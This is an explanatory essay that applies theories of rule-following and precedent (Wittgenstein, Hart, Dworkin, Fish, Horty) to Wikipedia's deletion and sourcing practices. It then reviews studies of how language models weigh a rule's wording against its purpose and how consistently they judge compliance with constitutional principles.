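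Many specialists reject this as a reading of Wittgenstein. The passage that states the paradox goes on to call it a misunderstanding, since "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", one that shows in what people do when they follow or break the rule. *The Paradox in PU § 201* (PU abbreviates the book's German title) notes that some scholars furiously accused Kripke of ignoring those lines, but that some of them had ignored the next lines, where Wittgenstein proposes to use "interpretation" only for replacing one statement of a rule with another. The essay argues that he was attacking the idea that understanding must always involve an interpretation. Elek Lane's *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations* goes further and argues that the passage undermines itself, so nobody should take from it either a definite theory about rules or opposition to one.

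Wikipedia illustrates the difference between these readings. An experienced editor who finds an unsourced insult in a biography removes it without first forming a theory of what "contentious" means. On the view that following a rule needn't involve interpreting it, understanding the policy means being able to act this way, which the editor learned by making edits and having others correct them. On Kripke's account, nothing about a newcomer considered alone would make their reading of the policy right or wrong, and the question would only make sense once there were other editors to compare that reading with.

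Both accounts raise doubts about the obvious remedy of writing more down. Wikipedia has surrounded its policies with footnotes, examples and essays, and an operator can put them all into a model's instructions. But these are also text, and a reader who interprets a policy oddly may interpret its footnote oddly too. In practice the regress usually stops early, because readers already know so much. Schauer says that, as an American lawyer, he can understand more of a New Zealand statute on company insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than of a French provision on free expression, a subject he knows a lot about. Knowing English is already a large part of knowing the practice, so a newcomer to Wikipedia doesn't need to be told that "citation" means a reference to a source and not a parking ticket.

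### Earlier chapters and trained readers

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought Hart's account was wrong about hard cases, where it leaves judges to choose. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he compares a judge to one of several novelists who each write a chapter of the same book. Every novelist after the first has to read the chapters so far, decide what kind of story they tell, and continue it as well as possible. A reading must fit most of what is already written. If several readings fit, the novelist should choose the one that makes the best book. A judge should likewise choose the reading that best justifies the law as a whole. On this view, hard cases usually have a better and a worse answer, even when the words of the rule don't settle them.

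Dworkin sympathised with an 1889 New York decision that stopped a young man from inheriting under the will of the grandfather he had murdered. According to Schauer, the majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the plain words of the statute gave him the property. But the majority relied on a principle, familiar from many other areas of law, that people shouldn't profit from their own wrongs. On Dworkin's view, earlier law called for this result. A sceptic could cite the numerous cases Schauer notes in which courts have let people inherit even though they were in some way responsible for the death.

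On this view a policy page is a summary of the plot so far. A newcomer who has read only the summary can write a plausible next chapter that contradicts chapter three. The closers of the schools discussion look like conscientious chain novelists, since they dropped the habit of keeping every school but carried the best reason for it forward as a duty to search harder. (How much any single past decision binds the next one is a further question, on which lawyers have several theories.)

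The literary critic Stanley Fish objected that "fit" can't constrain interpretation in the way Dworkin wants. Novelists can't check their own chapters against some fixed content in the earlier ones, because what they find there depends on how they have learned to read. Fish's best evidence is an incident he recounts in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980). He had left a reading list on the blackboard, a column of linguists' surnames. When his next class came in, he told them it was a religious poem of the type they had been studying, and they produced a detailed and ingenious interpretation of it. Fish credits meaning to "interpretive communities", groups of people whose shared training leads them to see the same things in a text. On this view, a policy page would have a clear meaning for Wikipedia's regulars because they share that kind of training.

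The law professor Owen Fiss worried that this left no standard to hold judges to. In *Objectivity and Interpretation* (1982), he argued that a profession has "disciplining rules" that set what material counts, how much weight to give it and what procedure to follow. Judges have to accept these rules as a condition of the office, whatever they think of a particular law, and others can use them to criticise a judgment. Wikipedia's instructions to closers are rules of this kind, and a critic such as Herostratus can measure a closing against them.

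Fish answered in 1984 with a story about a basketball coach. The coach has taught a player to dribble and shoot but never let him see a game. He sends the player on with the rule "take only good shots", explaining that a good shot is one from close to the basket with nobody in the way. With seconds left and the team a point behind, the player gets the ball in a crowd of opponents and holds it until the buzzer because he doesn't have a good shot. The coach could add a clause about the final seconds, but other situations would need their own clauses. Someone who had played a few games wouldn't need any of them. Fish concludes that disciplining rules are texts like any others, and that they guide only people who already know from their training how to apply them.

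Fiss and Fish agree that readers can't make a text mean whatever they like, but they disagree about what constrains them, and so about what would help an outsider. If Fiss is right, an agent that has Wikipedia's notability guideline should improve when its operator adds the rules for weighing arguments and sources. If Fish is right, it will improve much less than the operator expects until it has had something like an editor's experience. The story of the coach supports Fish only up to a point, because "good shot" is very vague, and the same player would have had no trouble applying the rule against stepping over the sideline.

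### Were editors breaking the rule in 2016?

Some of these views differ mainly in emphasis, and all of them imply that the rule bans the car from the park. But they lead to different answers to a question Wikipedia has faced. When editors routinely kept articles about secondary schools before 2017, were they misapplying the notability guideline, or was that what the guideline meant for schools?

A textualist would say that the editors had misapplied the test, however many of them there were and however long they did it. Fuller would ask whether the habit served the test's purpose, and it may have, if most schools have coverage in local newspapers that nobody has put online. Hart could say that the editors had a second, unwritten rule about schools, provided that they treated it as a standard and didn't merely tend to vote the same way. On Fish's account, an editor in 2016 who saw an article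 about a school simply saw a notable subject, so there was no gap between text and practice to explain.

Kripke's account has the most trouble with the 2017 debate, when editors split almost evenly over schools. While nearly everyone still agreed, that agreement could make "keep" the correct answer. But if correctness comes from agreement, neither side could be right once they split. Yet the editors argued as though one side could be, offering reasons, and the closers found some of those reasons better than others. A defender of Kripke can reply that the editors still agreed on what counts as a good argument. That is true, but it means that the number of editors holding each opinion about schools was never the test of correctness.

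Dworkin's view accounts for the argument more easily, because it allows that a whole community can misread its own rules and that someone can show this from the community's other commitments. Scalia's view allows this too, but the proof would come from the rule's text. This matters to any newcomer, human or AI, who reads the guideline, looks at what editors do and thinks they have it wrong. The newcomer can't be right if correctness is just agreement, but may be right on Dworkin's view. Showing that would take knowledge of the community's past decisions and discussions, which the policy page doesn't contain.

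## How does a past decision constrain the next one?

Dworkin's chain novelist has to write a chapter that fits the whole story so far. A judge often faces the narrower question of whether to treat a particular earlier case as a precedent, as one side wants. Wikipedia editors face a similar question when somebody defends an article by pointing to a similar one that survived a deletion debate. In countries whose courts build law out of past cases, such as England and the United States, a court can follow a precedent, distinguish it or overrule it.

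Suppose a court has excused an ambulance that drove into Hart's park to reach an injured child. A later court that excuses a fire engine on its way to a fire follows the precedent, because it decides the same way for the same reason. A court that fines an ambulance crew for driving in to buy ice cream distinguishes the precedent, because the crew's case differs in a way that matters. The precedent still protects the next ambulance on a call. To overrule it, a court would have to hold that the first ambulance was also wrong to drive in, and after that nobody could rely on the decision. Lower courts can distinguish a higher court's precedent but can't overrule it.

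It is hard to say which differences between cases justify departing from a precedent. No two cases are identical, so a precedent would never bind anyone if any difference were enough. But some differences must count, or the court would have to excuse the crew with the ice cream.

### A deletion debate in the reason model

In 2011, the philosopher John Horty published a precise account of how past decisions constrain later ones, related to an earlier proposal by the legal theorist Grant Lamond. Horty and Bench-Capon then connected this account to existing research on AI and law in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012). Their "reason model" is a set of definitions that anyone can apply with pencil and paper, not a language model.

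The reason model describes a case by its factors. A factor is a feature that favours one side whenever it is present. Imagine a deletion debate about a small theatre company. Two newspapers with no connection to the company have written about it, which favours keeping the article. Everything else that editors can find is a routine mention in a listing, which favours deleting it. The closer keeps the article and gives the newspaper coverage as the reason. Case 1 then looks like this:

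- Factors for keeping: {coverage}
- Factors for deleting: {routine mentions}
- Outcome: keep
- Reason: {coverage}

The reason has to come from the factors on the winning side, but it needn't include all of them.

The decision also produces a ranking. By keeping the article because of the coverage, the closer has treated that reason as stronger than every set of opposing factors present in the case. Here there is only one opposing factor, so the result is

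{coverage} > {routine mentions}

If there were two opposing factors, the coverage would outrank each of them alone and both together. Any larger set of factors for keeping that includes the coverage also outranks the routine mentions.

The next closer's decision has to be consistent with the rankings from earlier cases. The closer can test a possible decision by adding the rankings it would produce to the earlier ones. If the combined rankings place one set of factors both above and below another, the reason model rules the decision out. Otherwise the closer is free to make it.

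Suppose the next article is about a company with the same kind of coverage, the same routine mentions and a national award. A closer who wanted to delete it could cite only the routine mentions. Deleting it would rank {routine mentions} above every set of factors for keeping it, including {coverage}, but Case 1 ranked {coverage} above {routine mentions}. So the closer has to keep the article, as most people would expect, since the second company has the same factors in its favor as the first and an award as well.

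Now take away the award and suppose instead that the article reads like an advertisement. A closer who deletes it because of the promotional writing produces the ranking

{promotional writing} > {coverage}

The closer has distinguished Case 1 without contradicting it, because the first article contained no promotional writing. The closer could also cite the promotional writing and the routine mentions together, but not the routine mentions alone, because that would again rank them above the coverage. Two closers could therefore delete the same article for different reasons, and only one of them would have followed the precedent.

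Case 1 also lets the closer keep the advertisement, and either choice affects later cases. If the closer deletes it for the promotional writing alone, then a third article with coverage and promotional writing, but no routine mentions, must be deleted too. If the stated reason is the promotional writing and routine mentions together, a later closer may still keep that third article, because nobody has said that promotional writing is enough by itself. Horty and Bench-Capon note that a court can weaken the constraint on later courts by including more factors in its reason. If the closer instead follows Case 1 and keeps the advertisement because of its coverage, that decision ranks coverage above promotional writing, and the next closer can no longer use promotional writing to distinguish an article from Case 1.

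Horty had earlier described a simpler "result model", in which the stated reason doesn't matter. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains it, a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome. Under this model, the company with the award must still be kept. But suppose that company had come first and the closer had kept it because of its coverage. A company with the same coverage and no award has a weaker case, so the result model would let the next closer delete it. The reason model would not, because the first closer treated the coverage as sufficient.

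A stricter account, which the legal theorist Larry Alexander prefers, turns the reason into a rule that any article whose subject has coverage must be kept. A closer faced with the advertisement would then have to keep it or overrule Case 1. The strict account has some merit, because a rule that gives way whenever a new factor turns up constrains later closers only weakly. Horty and Bench-Capon accept that precedents contain rules but treat them as defeasible, meaning that a stronger reason can defeat them. This suits deletion debates better, since a closer who keeps one theatre company because of two newspaper articles hasn't thought about every other subject that might have the same coverage.

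### What counts as a factor

Someone still has to draw up the list of factors. If the list included the colour of the theatre's front door, a closer could use a difference in colour to avoid following almost any precedent. Counting factors doesn't help either. Horty and Bench-Capon stress that one factor may outweigh several, and that the number of factors depends on how the analyst divides up the facts. For example, two newspaper articles could be counted as one factor or two.

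Wikipedia's editors have written down part of the list, mostly as things that don't count. The essay *Arguments to avoid in deletion discussions* tells them not to rely on the number of search results, the age or length of an article, or how many people have edited it. An editor who argues that a precedent doesn't apply because the new article has existed since 2004 won't persuade a closer who accepts this essay. The essay is only advice, though, and it warns that the arguments it lists aren't always invalid.

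Editors must also decide whether the facts of a case amount to a factor. The same essay counts a major award that the media report on, but not a high-school poetry contest. It is even less clear whether promotional writing counts. Wikipedia's deletion outcomes page says blatant advertising can lead to "speedy deletion", which skips the usual debate, but the essay says an article's current low quality is no reason to delete it. A closer could therefore refuse to distinguish the advertisement from Case 1, arguing that somebody should rewrite it instead.

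*Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) treats this as a separate role for precedent. In its terms, Case 1 is a preference precedent because it ranks one side's factors above the other's. An ascription precedent settles whether certain facts amount to a factor, such as whether a poetry contest counts as an award. A framework precedent divides a case into issues. The 2017 closing on secondary schools did something similar when it separated whether a school exists from whether it has coverage.

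The reason model also requires a reason for each decision, and real decisions often don't include one. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely, if ever, state the rule behind a decision. They assume for simplicity that the rule is plain and that each case has just one. In a deletion debate, ten editors may want to keep an article for four different reasons. Schneider, Passant and Decker (2012), in *Deletion Discussions in Wikipedia*, analysed such debates in terms of decision factors, but a list of the factors that participants raised doesn't show which ones the closer relied on.

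Wikipedia's deletion outcomes page notes that debates about breaking news events frequently end in no consensus, so the article stays by default. In the reason model, such a result shouldn't rank either side's reasons above the other's. An agent that recorded each one as a decision to keep the article would conclude that a burst of news coverage outweighs the objections, although no closer had found that.

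### Why past decisions don't bind editors

Wikipedia's advice page on precedents says they are not binding, because Wikipedia "is not a bureaucracy", but that editors should still be "very inclined" to follow them. It ranks policies and guidelines highest, as precedents for the whole encyclopedia. Conventions for one type of article come next, such as the standard opening sentence for articles on US presidential elections, followed by agreements about a single article.

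An editor who wants to set aside a higher-level precedent should ask whether it addresses this issue, whether following it would lead to a seriously bad outcome here, and whether the people who made it would have wanted it to apply. An editor who wants to change a precedent at the same level should ask whether circumstances have changed, how strong the earlier agreement was, how many people reached it, and whether it was "egregiously wrong" or is hard to work with.

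These tests are looser than Horty's. In the reason model, a closer can't depart from a precedent just because it led to a bad outcome, and has to name a factor that was missing from the earlier case. The reason model also gives every decision the same weight, whether three people took part or a hundred. The guide's attention to turnout makes sense on a site where a few volunteers may settle one question and a large crowd another.

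Ordinary editors can also overrule one another's content decisions, because no higher body rules on content. The Arbitration Committee, a panel that handles the most intractable disputes, can issue binding decisions that override consensus, but under Wikipedia's consensus policy it doesn't settle content disputes or change policy. Under the same policy, consensus can change, and editors are especially welcome to raise arguments or circumstances that nobody considered the first time.

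The policy protects settled questions a little. Trying to change a recent consensus can count as disruptive, and so can "forum shopping", which means raising the same issue on several boards in the hope of a better answer. The policy doesn't define "recent". An editor who knows that a change would undo the result of a past discussion should usually propose it in a new discussion first. An editor who reverts a change and gives only "against consensus" as the reason should link to the discussion where editors reached that consensus.

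Because wide agreement overrides narrow agreement, editors who doubt a general practice have good reason to take it to a larger forum. For example, the closing statements in two debates, about Eden English School Btl and Bal Vikash Secondary School, recommended a request for comment on the notability of schools, and the 2017 discussion at Wikipedia's village pump followed.

Pointing to a similar article is often a weak argument on Wikipedia, although courts routinely reason from similar cases. Anyone can create an article, so the existence of one shows very little. Wikipedia's essay on deletion arguments to avoid mentions a hoax article, *Gaius Flavius Antoninus*, that went undetected for more than eight years. Its survival set no precedent, because nobody had decided to keep it. The essay adds that articles which met older, laxer standards are not exempt when the standards rise.

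An article that editors have debated and kept is better evidence. In *No Exceptions to Notability*, the editor Brainy J accepts that such a result suggests a similar topic is also notable, but warns that the two topics may differ in some essential way, or that standards may have changed so much that editors would no longer keep the first article. In law, the first problem would be a ground for distinguishing the earlier case, and the second would be closer to overruling it, though perhaps without any announcement.

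### Lists of settled questions

Past decisions don't bind Wikipedia editors, but editors still don't want to keep having the same arguments about a source. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* page summarises their recurring discussions about sources. Editors set it up in 2018, according to Wikipedia's article *Perennial sources list*, and it sorts sources into five categories. A rating doesn't approve a source for every use or ban it from the site. The list leaves out sources that editors haven't discussed repeatedly, so a source's absence isn't a judgment of its reliability.

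Many of the list's entries work like ascription precedents. Editors have to agree that a newspaper is reliable before one of its articles can count as coverage in a reliable source, and the list shows whether they have already debated this. Each entry gives a status, links to past discussions, the year of the latest one and a short summary.

The summaries matter because a status by itself is easy to misread. In 2018, editors agreed to "deprecate" the American political site Occupy Democrats. Wikipedia's perennial sources list describes the decision as "à la the Daily Mail", so editors had an earlier ruling on that British newspaper as a model. Deprecation means that editors can't cite the site for facts, but they can still cite it for its own opinions if they attribute them. An agent that deleted every reference to Occupy Democrats would also remove citations that the decision allows.

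The entry for the broadcaster 112 Ukraine in Wikipedia's perennial sources list shows how a precedent can turn out to be narrower than it looked. A 2019 request for comment deprecated the broadcaster as part of a group of sources associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, without giving a reason specific to it. In 2020, editors pointed out that this discussion had never explicitly dealt with 112 Ukraine. They discussed it separately and reached a rough consensus that it was generally unreliable, which is its current status.

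Wikipedia's deletion outcomes page does a similar job for types of article. Its more useful entries record what changes the usual result. Being a city councillor doesn't make someone notable, but precedent has favoured keeping articles about councillors in internationally famous cities such as Toronto and Tokyo. A small-town mayor may also qualify as the first LGBT person elected to office in the country, if the national or international press, and not only local press, has covered it. An editor can use such an entry to distinguish an ordinary mayor from an exceptional one without reading old debates.

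Under the page's guidance, editors are also supposed to give a reason, based on common sense or the guidelines, if they think a common outcome shouldn't apply to a particular article. This is a weak form of precedent, in which the usual result is the default but a good argument can override it.

### What an agent has to keep track of

Suppose an agent in 2018 searches the archive for debates about secondary schools and finds two with the same facts. In both, sources proved that the school existed, but nobody found substantial coverage of it. Editors kept the first article in 2014 because the school existed. In 2018, after searching the local newspapers, they deleted the second for lack of coverage. The first decision ranks {existence} above {no coverage}, and the second does the reverse, so the two precedents require opposite outcomes for a third school with the same facts.

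Horty and Bench-Capon leave overruling aside, although they recognise that preferences may differ between times and jurisdictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* resolves such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts that made them. Dates are easy to apply to Wikipedia, and in this example they favour deletion because the village pump closing came between the two debates. Rank is harder to apply because its nearest equivalent is how widely the community took part. An agent that always followed the newest decision would go wrong when that decision came from a debate in which four people had overlooked the 2017 closing.

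So for each past decision, an agent needs, besides the "keep" or "delete" label, the factors that were present, the reason the closer gave (if any), the date, the size of the discussion, and any later discussion that narrowed or reversed the decision. It also has to compare cases. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a procedure for this in which a person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply.

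Reversals are the hardest to record because they may change the accepted reason without changing many outcomes. During the 2017 debate, TonyBallioni had "zero hope" that editors would apply a stricter test to secondary schools in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain or the United States, and expected them to argue over whether extensive local coverage counted, then probably decide in the school's favour. If that prediction was right, an agent that looked only at outcomes for British schools would miss the reversal and might keep giving the reason that the 2017 closers had discouraged.

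## Can language models weigh a rule's wording against its purpose?

Even an agent with a complete record of past decisions would meet cases that nobody has decided. It would have to rely on the rule's wording and whatever it knew of the rule's purpose, like a judge deciding whether a toy car breaks the ban on vehicles in Hart's park. Researchers have tested language models on such cases, mostly with everyday rules and short invented stories. Some were impressed, while others concluded that the models are too erratic to trust.

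### Four customers and a ban on dogs

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, ran five experiments on 13 models. In one of their stories, a restaurant puts up a notice forbidding dogs, to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. Four people then come in:

| | Disturbs customers | Disturbs nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a dog** | Vicky, with a noisy dog | Louis, with a well-behaved service dog |
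| **Has no dog** | Paula, with a squawking parrot | Josh, having lunch with a friend |

Vicky breaks the rule on any reading and Josh on none. Louis breaks only its wording, and Paula only its purpose. Because the stories cover all four combinations, researchers can measure separately how much the wording and the purpose affect a judgment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person "broke the rule". (Someone can think that Louis broke it and still want to let him in, so the ratings don't show who would grant an exception.)

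Earlier studies had found that models answer questions about a rule's wording and purpose much as people do. But the stories used in those studies were already on the web, so the models might have memorized them. For their first experiment, Nunes and colleagues wrote a matching set of new stories after the training cutoffs of the four models they tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2). They gave each of 115 people, and each of 240 runs per model, either the old set or the new one. The rules concerned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in a home and the shooting of wild animals.

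On the old stories, breaking a rule's wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points and the models' ratings by 3.08 to 4.2 points. Breaking its purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.56 points. Every model therefore responded to both, but more strongly to wording.

Nunes and colleagues had matched the new stories to the old ones, so they predicted the same results. But people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, where its effect fell to 2.78 points. All four models also gave the wording less weight, with effects between 2.62 and 3.54 points, and they gave the purpose more weight, between 2.43 and 3.19 points. Nobody knows what in the new stories caused this. Nunes and colleagues regard it as evidence that the models have grasped the concept of a rule, because a model only repeating remembered answers could hardly have picked up a difference that the researchers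 had missed.

That argument is clever, but the evidence from people is weak. Their shift was a third of a point and only just statistically significant. The models' shift was larger, and familiarity may explain part of it, since they could have seen the old stories in training but not the new ones. Whether or not the argument holds, the models responded to both wording and purpose in stories they could not have memorised.

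The second experiment used newer and smaller models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 7 meant strong disagreement. Wording and purpose both affected the ratings under every variation, with estimated effects of 1.75 to 2.72 for wording and 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775.

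These correlations are less impressive than they look, because half the cases are easy. Suppose breaking a rule's wording adds three points to people's ratings and breaking its purpose adds two. A model that ignored purpose would still be right about the easy cases, Vicky and Josh, and its ratings would correlate with people's at about 0.83. The separate effect of purpose on a model's ratings is better evidence that the model weighs both wording and purpose.

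### Telling a model to hurry

The next two experiments relied on how timing affects human judgment. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more weight to its wording when they have to wait 15 seconds. A model that answers with a single number does the same amount of processing whatever the prompt says about time. Nunes and colleagues reasoned that a model that understood rules would ignore a reminder to answer in four seconds, while one repeating published findings would imitate hurried people.

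The reminders had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. When told to hurry, Gemini Pro classified people like Louis as having broken the rule in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent when told to wait. This matches the human pattern, and Claude 3 Opus moved the same way, but neither model treated cases like Paula's as people do. All four newer models reacted to the reminders. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash reacted as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 did the opposite and gave purpose more weight when told to wait. The phrasing of the instructions changed these reactions much more than it changed the effects of the rule's wording and purpose.

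It is hard to conclude much from this, because some of the instructions told the model that it was a participant in a study. A model that then answered like a hurried participant might just have been playing that part.

In the fifth experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied how much five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. This made no detectable difference for three of them. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording somewhat less weight, and the open model GPT-OSS found fewer violations. Nunes and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply rules fluently, without working through an argument.

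They also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It tended to rely on the rule's wording, even in cases where someone had violated only its purpose, and seldom mentioned that purpose. If that holds more widely, a model could reach a sensible verdict about Paula's parrot but give reasons that don't support it. This would be a serious weakness on Wikipedia, because a closer weighs the reasons.

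### Models agree with themselves too much

People's ratings of these cases varied far more than ratings from repeated runs of the same model. In the first experiment, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread, was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. Nunes and colleagues tried to prevent this difference by adjusting each model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The difference was still statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and some models gave the same answer to a story every time.

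In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) found the same uniformity when they asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less than people's, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

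Uniform answers are useful for some purposes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models disagree with one another much less than people do, even across model families, settings and prompts, and treats this as an advantage. But Patel and colleagues suggest that models converge partly because developers train them on overlapping collections of text. If so, ten models that agree may be closer to one independent opinion than to ten. Uniform answers also hide disagreement among people. Editors split almost evenly over secondary schools in 2017, and a model that gave the same answer in all 240 runs would not reveal that split.

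### One question, nine wordings

Some American judges have started asking chatbots what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about an in-ground trampoline, and later asked about "physically restrained". He reasoned that models are trained on so much everyday English that they can predict how people normally use a word.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 138 short disputes drawn from real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers a car and its accessories, and the question is whether that includes a GPS navigator damaged in an accident. About 30 people had already judged each dispute. The researchers gave every dispute to 15 models and worded the question nine ways. For example, they asked whether the customer was covered, whether the customer was not covered,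 and whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage. The facts stayed the same, so a reliable reader would reach the same verdict each time.

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute gave the same verdict under every wording of the question. Asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it agreed that the customer was "not covered", instead of "covered", changed the share of verdicts in the customer's favour by more than 40 percentage points. Under the plainest wording, three models each gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes, whatever the facts. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a lawyer could rephrase a question until the model gave the answer the client wanted.

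The figure of nine in 2,070 understates how consistent the better models were, because one differing verdict among the nine wordings counts as a failure. One of the wordings asks whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered, which Purushothama and colleagues admit is hard for people too. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, though, the models overall kept the same verdict across the other five only a third of the time.

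GPT-4 also came closest to human judgment. With the plainest wording, its answers accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the customer was covered. If researchers had known the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities, they could have used them to predict the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing "covered". But GPT-4 made some odd errors. In one dispute, a sculptor called Belinda fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source, "such as a burst pipe". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her.

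### Why the results conflict

The choice of models explains part of the conflict. Purushothama and colleagues used models with little training beyond reading text, because Newsom's argument rests on how much text models have read. They tested models ranging from GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, to GPT-4, and the larger models did better. They report that Petersen and colleagues later tried GPT-5 on similar disputes. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was fairly steady across wordings but still didn't match human judgment well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, likewise find that leading commercial models depend less on phrasing but can still give an implausible yes or no. They recommend using models, if at all, to list arguments on both sides for a person to check.

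The tasks differ too. The restaurant story states the rule's single purpose in one sentence, so a model never has to work out what the rule is for or choose between competing aims. The insurance disputes give no purpose and depend on what a word like "accessory" covers. Wikipedia's notability test raises both problems. It serves more than one purpose, and a model applying it must decide whether three paragraphs in a local paper amount to "significant coverage".

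The studies' findings may differ mainly because they measure robustness differently. Nunes and colleagues treat a model as robust if wording and purpose still affect its ratings, on average, after they change the prompt, though their own analysis shows that the prompt also changed the ratings. A model could move its rating of Louis from 3 to 6 and still pass this test, provided that it still rated customers with dogs higher on average than customers without. Purushothama and colleagues require the verdict in each dispute to stay the same across all nine wordings. A model can easily pass the first test and fail the second, so the two sets of findings don't contradict each other. The stricter test is the relevant one for an editor who asks a model about one article, because that editor gets a single answer rather than an average over many.

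The studies found more similar levels of agreement with people than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4 had the best result in the insurance study, explaining 60% of the variation. The lowest correlation in Nunes and colleagues' second experiment, 0.775, gives the same share when squared, although that experiment used an easier task and newer models. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) also argues that supporters of these methods rely on faulty assumptions about what judging involves, an objection that better scores alone wouldn't answer.

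### Principles that models enforce on other models

AI companies also write rules for their own systems. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles in plain English. A model criticises and revises its answers using those principles, and then a model judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Training pushes the final system towards the preferred answers, so any confusion about what a principle means also affects the training.

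In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much confusion there is over how to interpret rules. They turned principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models into 56 rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five openly available models then judged whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied. The team drew 5,000 conversations for its tests and used 1,000 of them to compare all 56 rules.

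They measured disagreement by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the judges say that a reply complies and the rest say that it doesn't, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The maximum, 1, would require an even split.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

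He and colleagues also told the judges to read each rule either narrowly, keeping to its words, or broadly, in light of its purpose. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict the judge gave when it wasn't told how to read the rule. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, but most leaned narrow on a rule against toxicity and racism, while broad readings dominated completely on one about existential risks. A developer who doesn't specify a reading therefore gets a mixture of the two that depends on the model and the rule. Models in experiments by Nunes and colleagues gave more weight to wording, so models in general can't be said to favour either wording or purpose.

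Telling the judges how to read the rules reduced disagreement, but more for some rules than others. He and colleagues tried 12 reading strategies, ten of them adapted from the detailed maxims that courts use, on the five rules that had divided the judges most. For all five, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

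Redrafting the rules had a much larger effect. For this test, He and colleagues had a single judge model apply all 12 strategies, so entropy measured disagreement between readings. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for versions that reduced the disagreement. For the five rules they worked on, average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. Average entropy would be 0.41 if one of the 12 readings differed from the rest in every conversation, and 0.03 if this happened in roughly one conversation in twelve.

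One of these rules originally said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version says that it must not "promote or condone" them, which would end arguments over replies that have nothing to do with these subjects. A strict reader might say that a pasta recipe breaks the first version because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe plainly complies with the second. The new rule also demands less. Seven people checked the revisions for changes in meaning, and for each version the researchers selected, most of the seven saw no substantial change. But a judge that approved every reply would have an entropy of zero, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not be the ones the rule's author wanted.

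### What a constitution for AI lacks

Clearer drafting can't anticipate every case, and law has other ways to constrain interpretation. Legislatures leave records of their debates, courts follow earlier rulings, and higher courts correct lower ones. He et al. point out that constitutional AI has no counterpart to these. Developers leave no record of what they meant by a principle, the model's earlier judgments don't bind its later ones, and nobody can appeal. Chen and Zhang's procedure for retrieving past cases is an early attempt to supply precedents.

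In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry that when a word has several legitimate meanings, a model usually picks one, and people lose the chance to argue about it. Their examples include AI constitutions and judges' questions about what words mean. They accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful, and that institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time. But institutions usually do it through a known procedure that people can challenge.

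Many of Wikipedia's policies are about as vague as the principles for Claude, but editors have informal versions of all three safeguards. They can read the archived arguments behind a rule, look up how similar cases ended, and take a disputed reading to a noticeboard. Like the judges in He and colleagues' experiments, a model given only a guideline's text has none of these safeguards.

### The wrong people to match

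These experiments mostly compare models with members of the public, when they compare them with people at all. That comparison is right for a judge who wants to know what "landscaping" ordinarily means, but less useful for a rulebook whose terms have acquired special meanings among its users.

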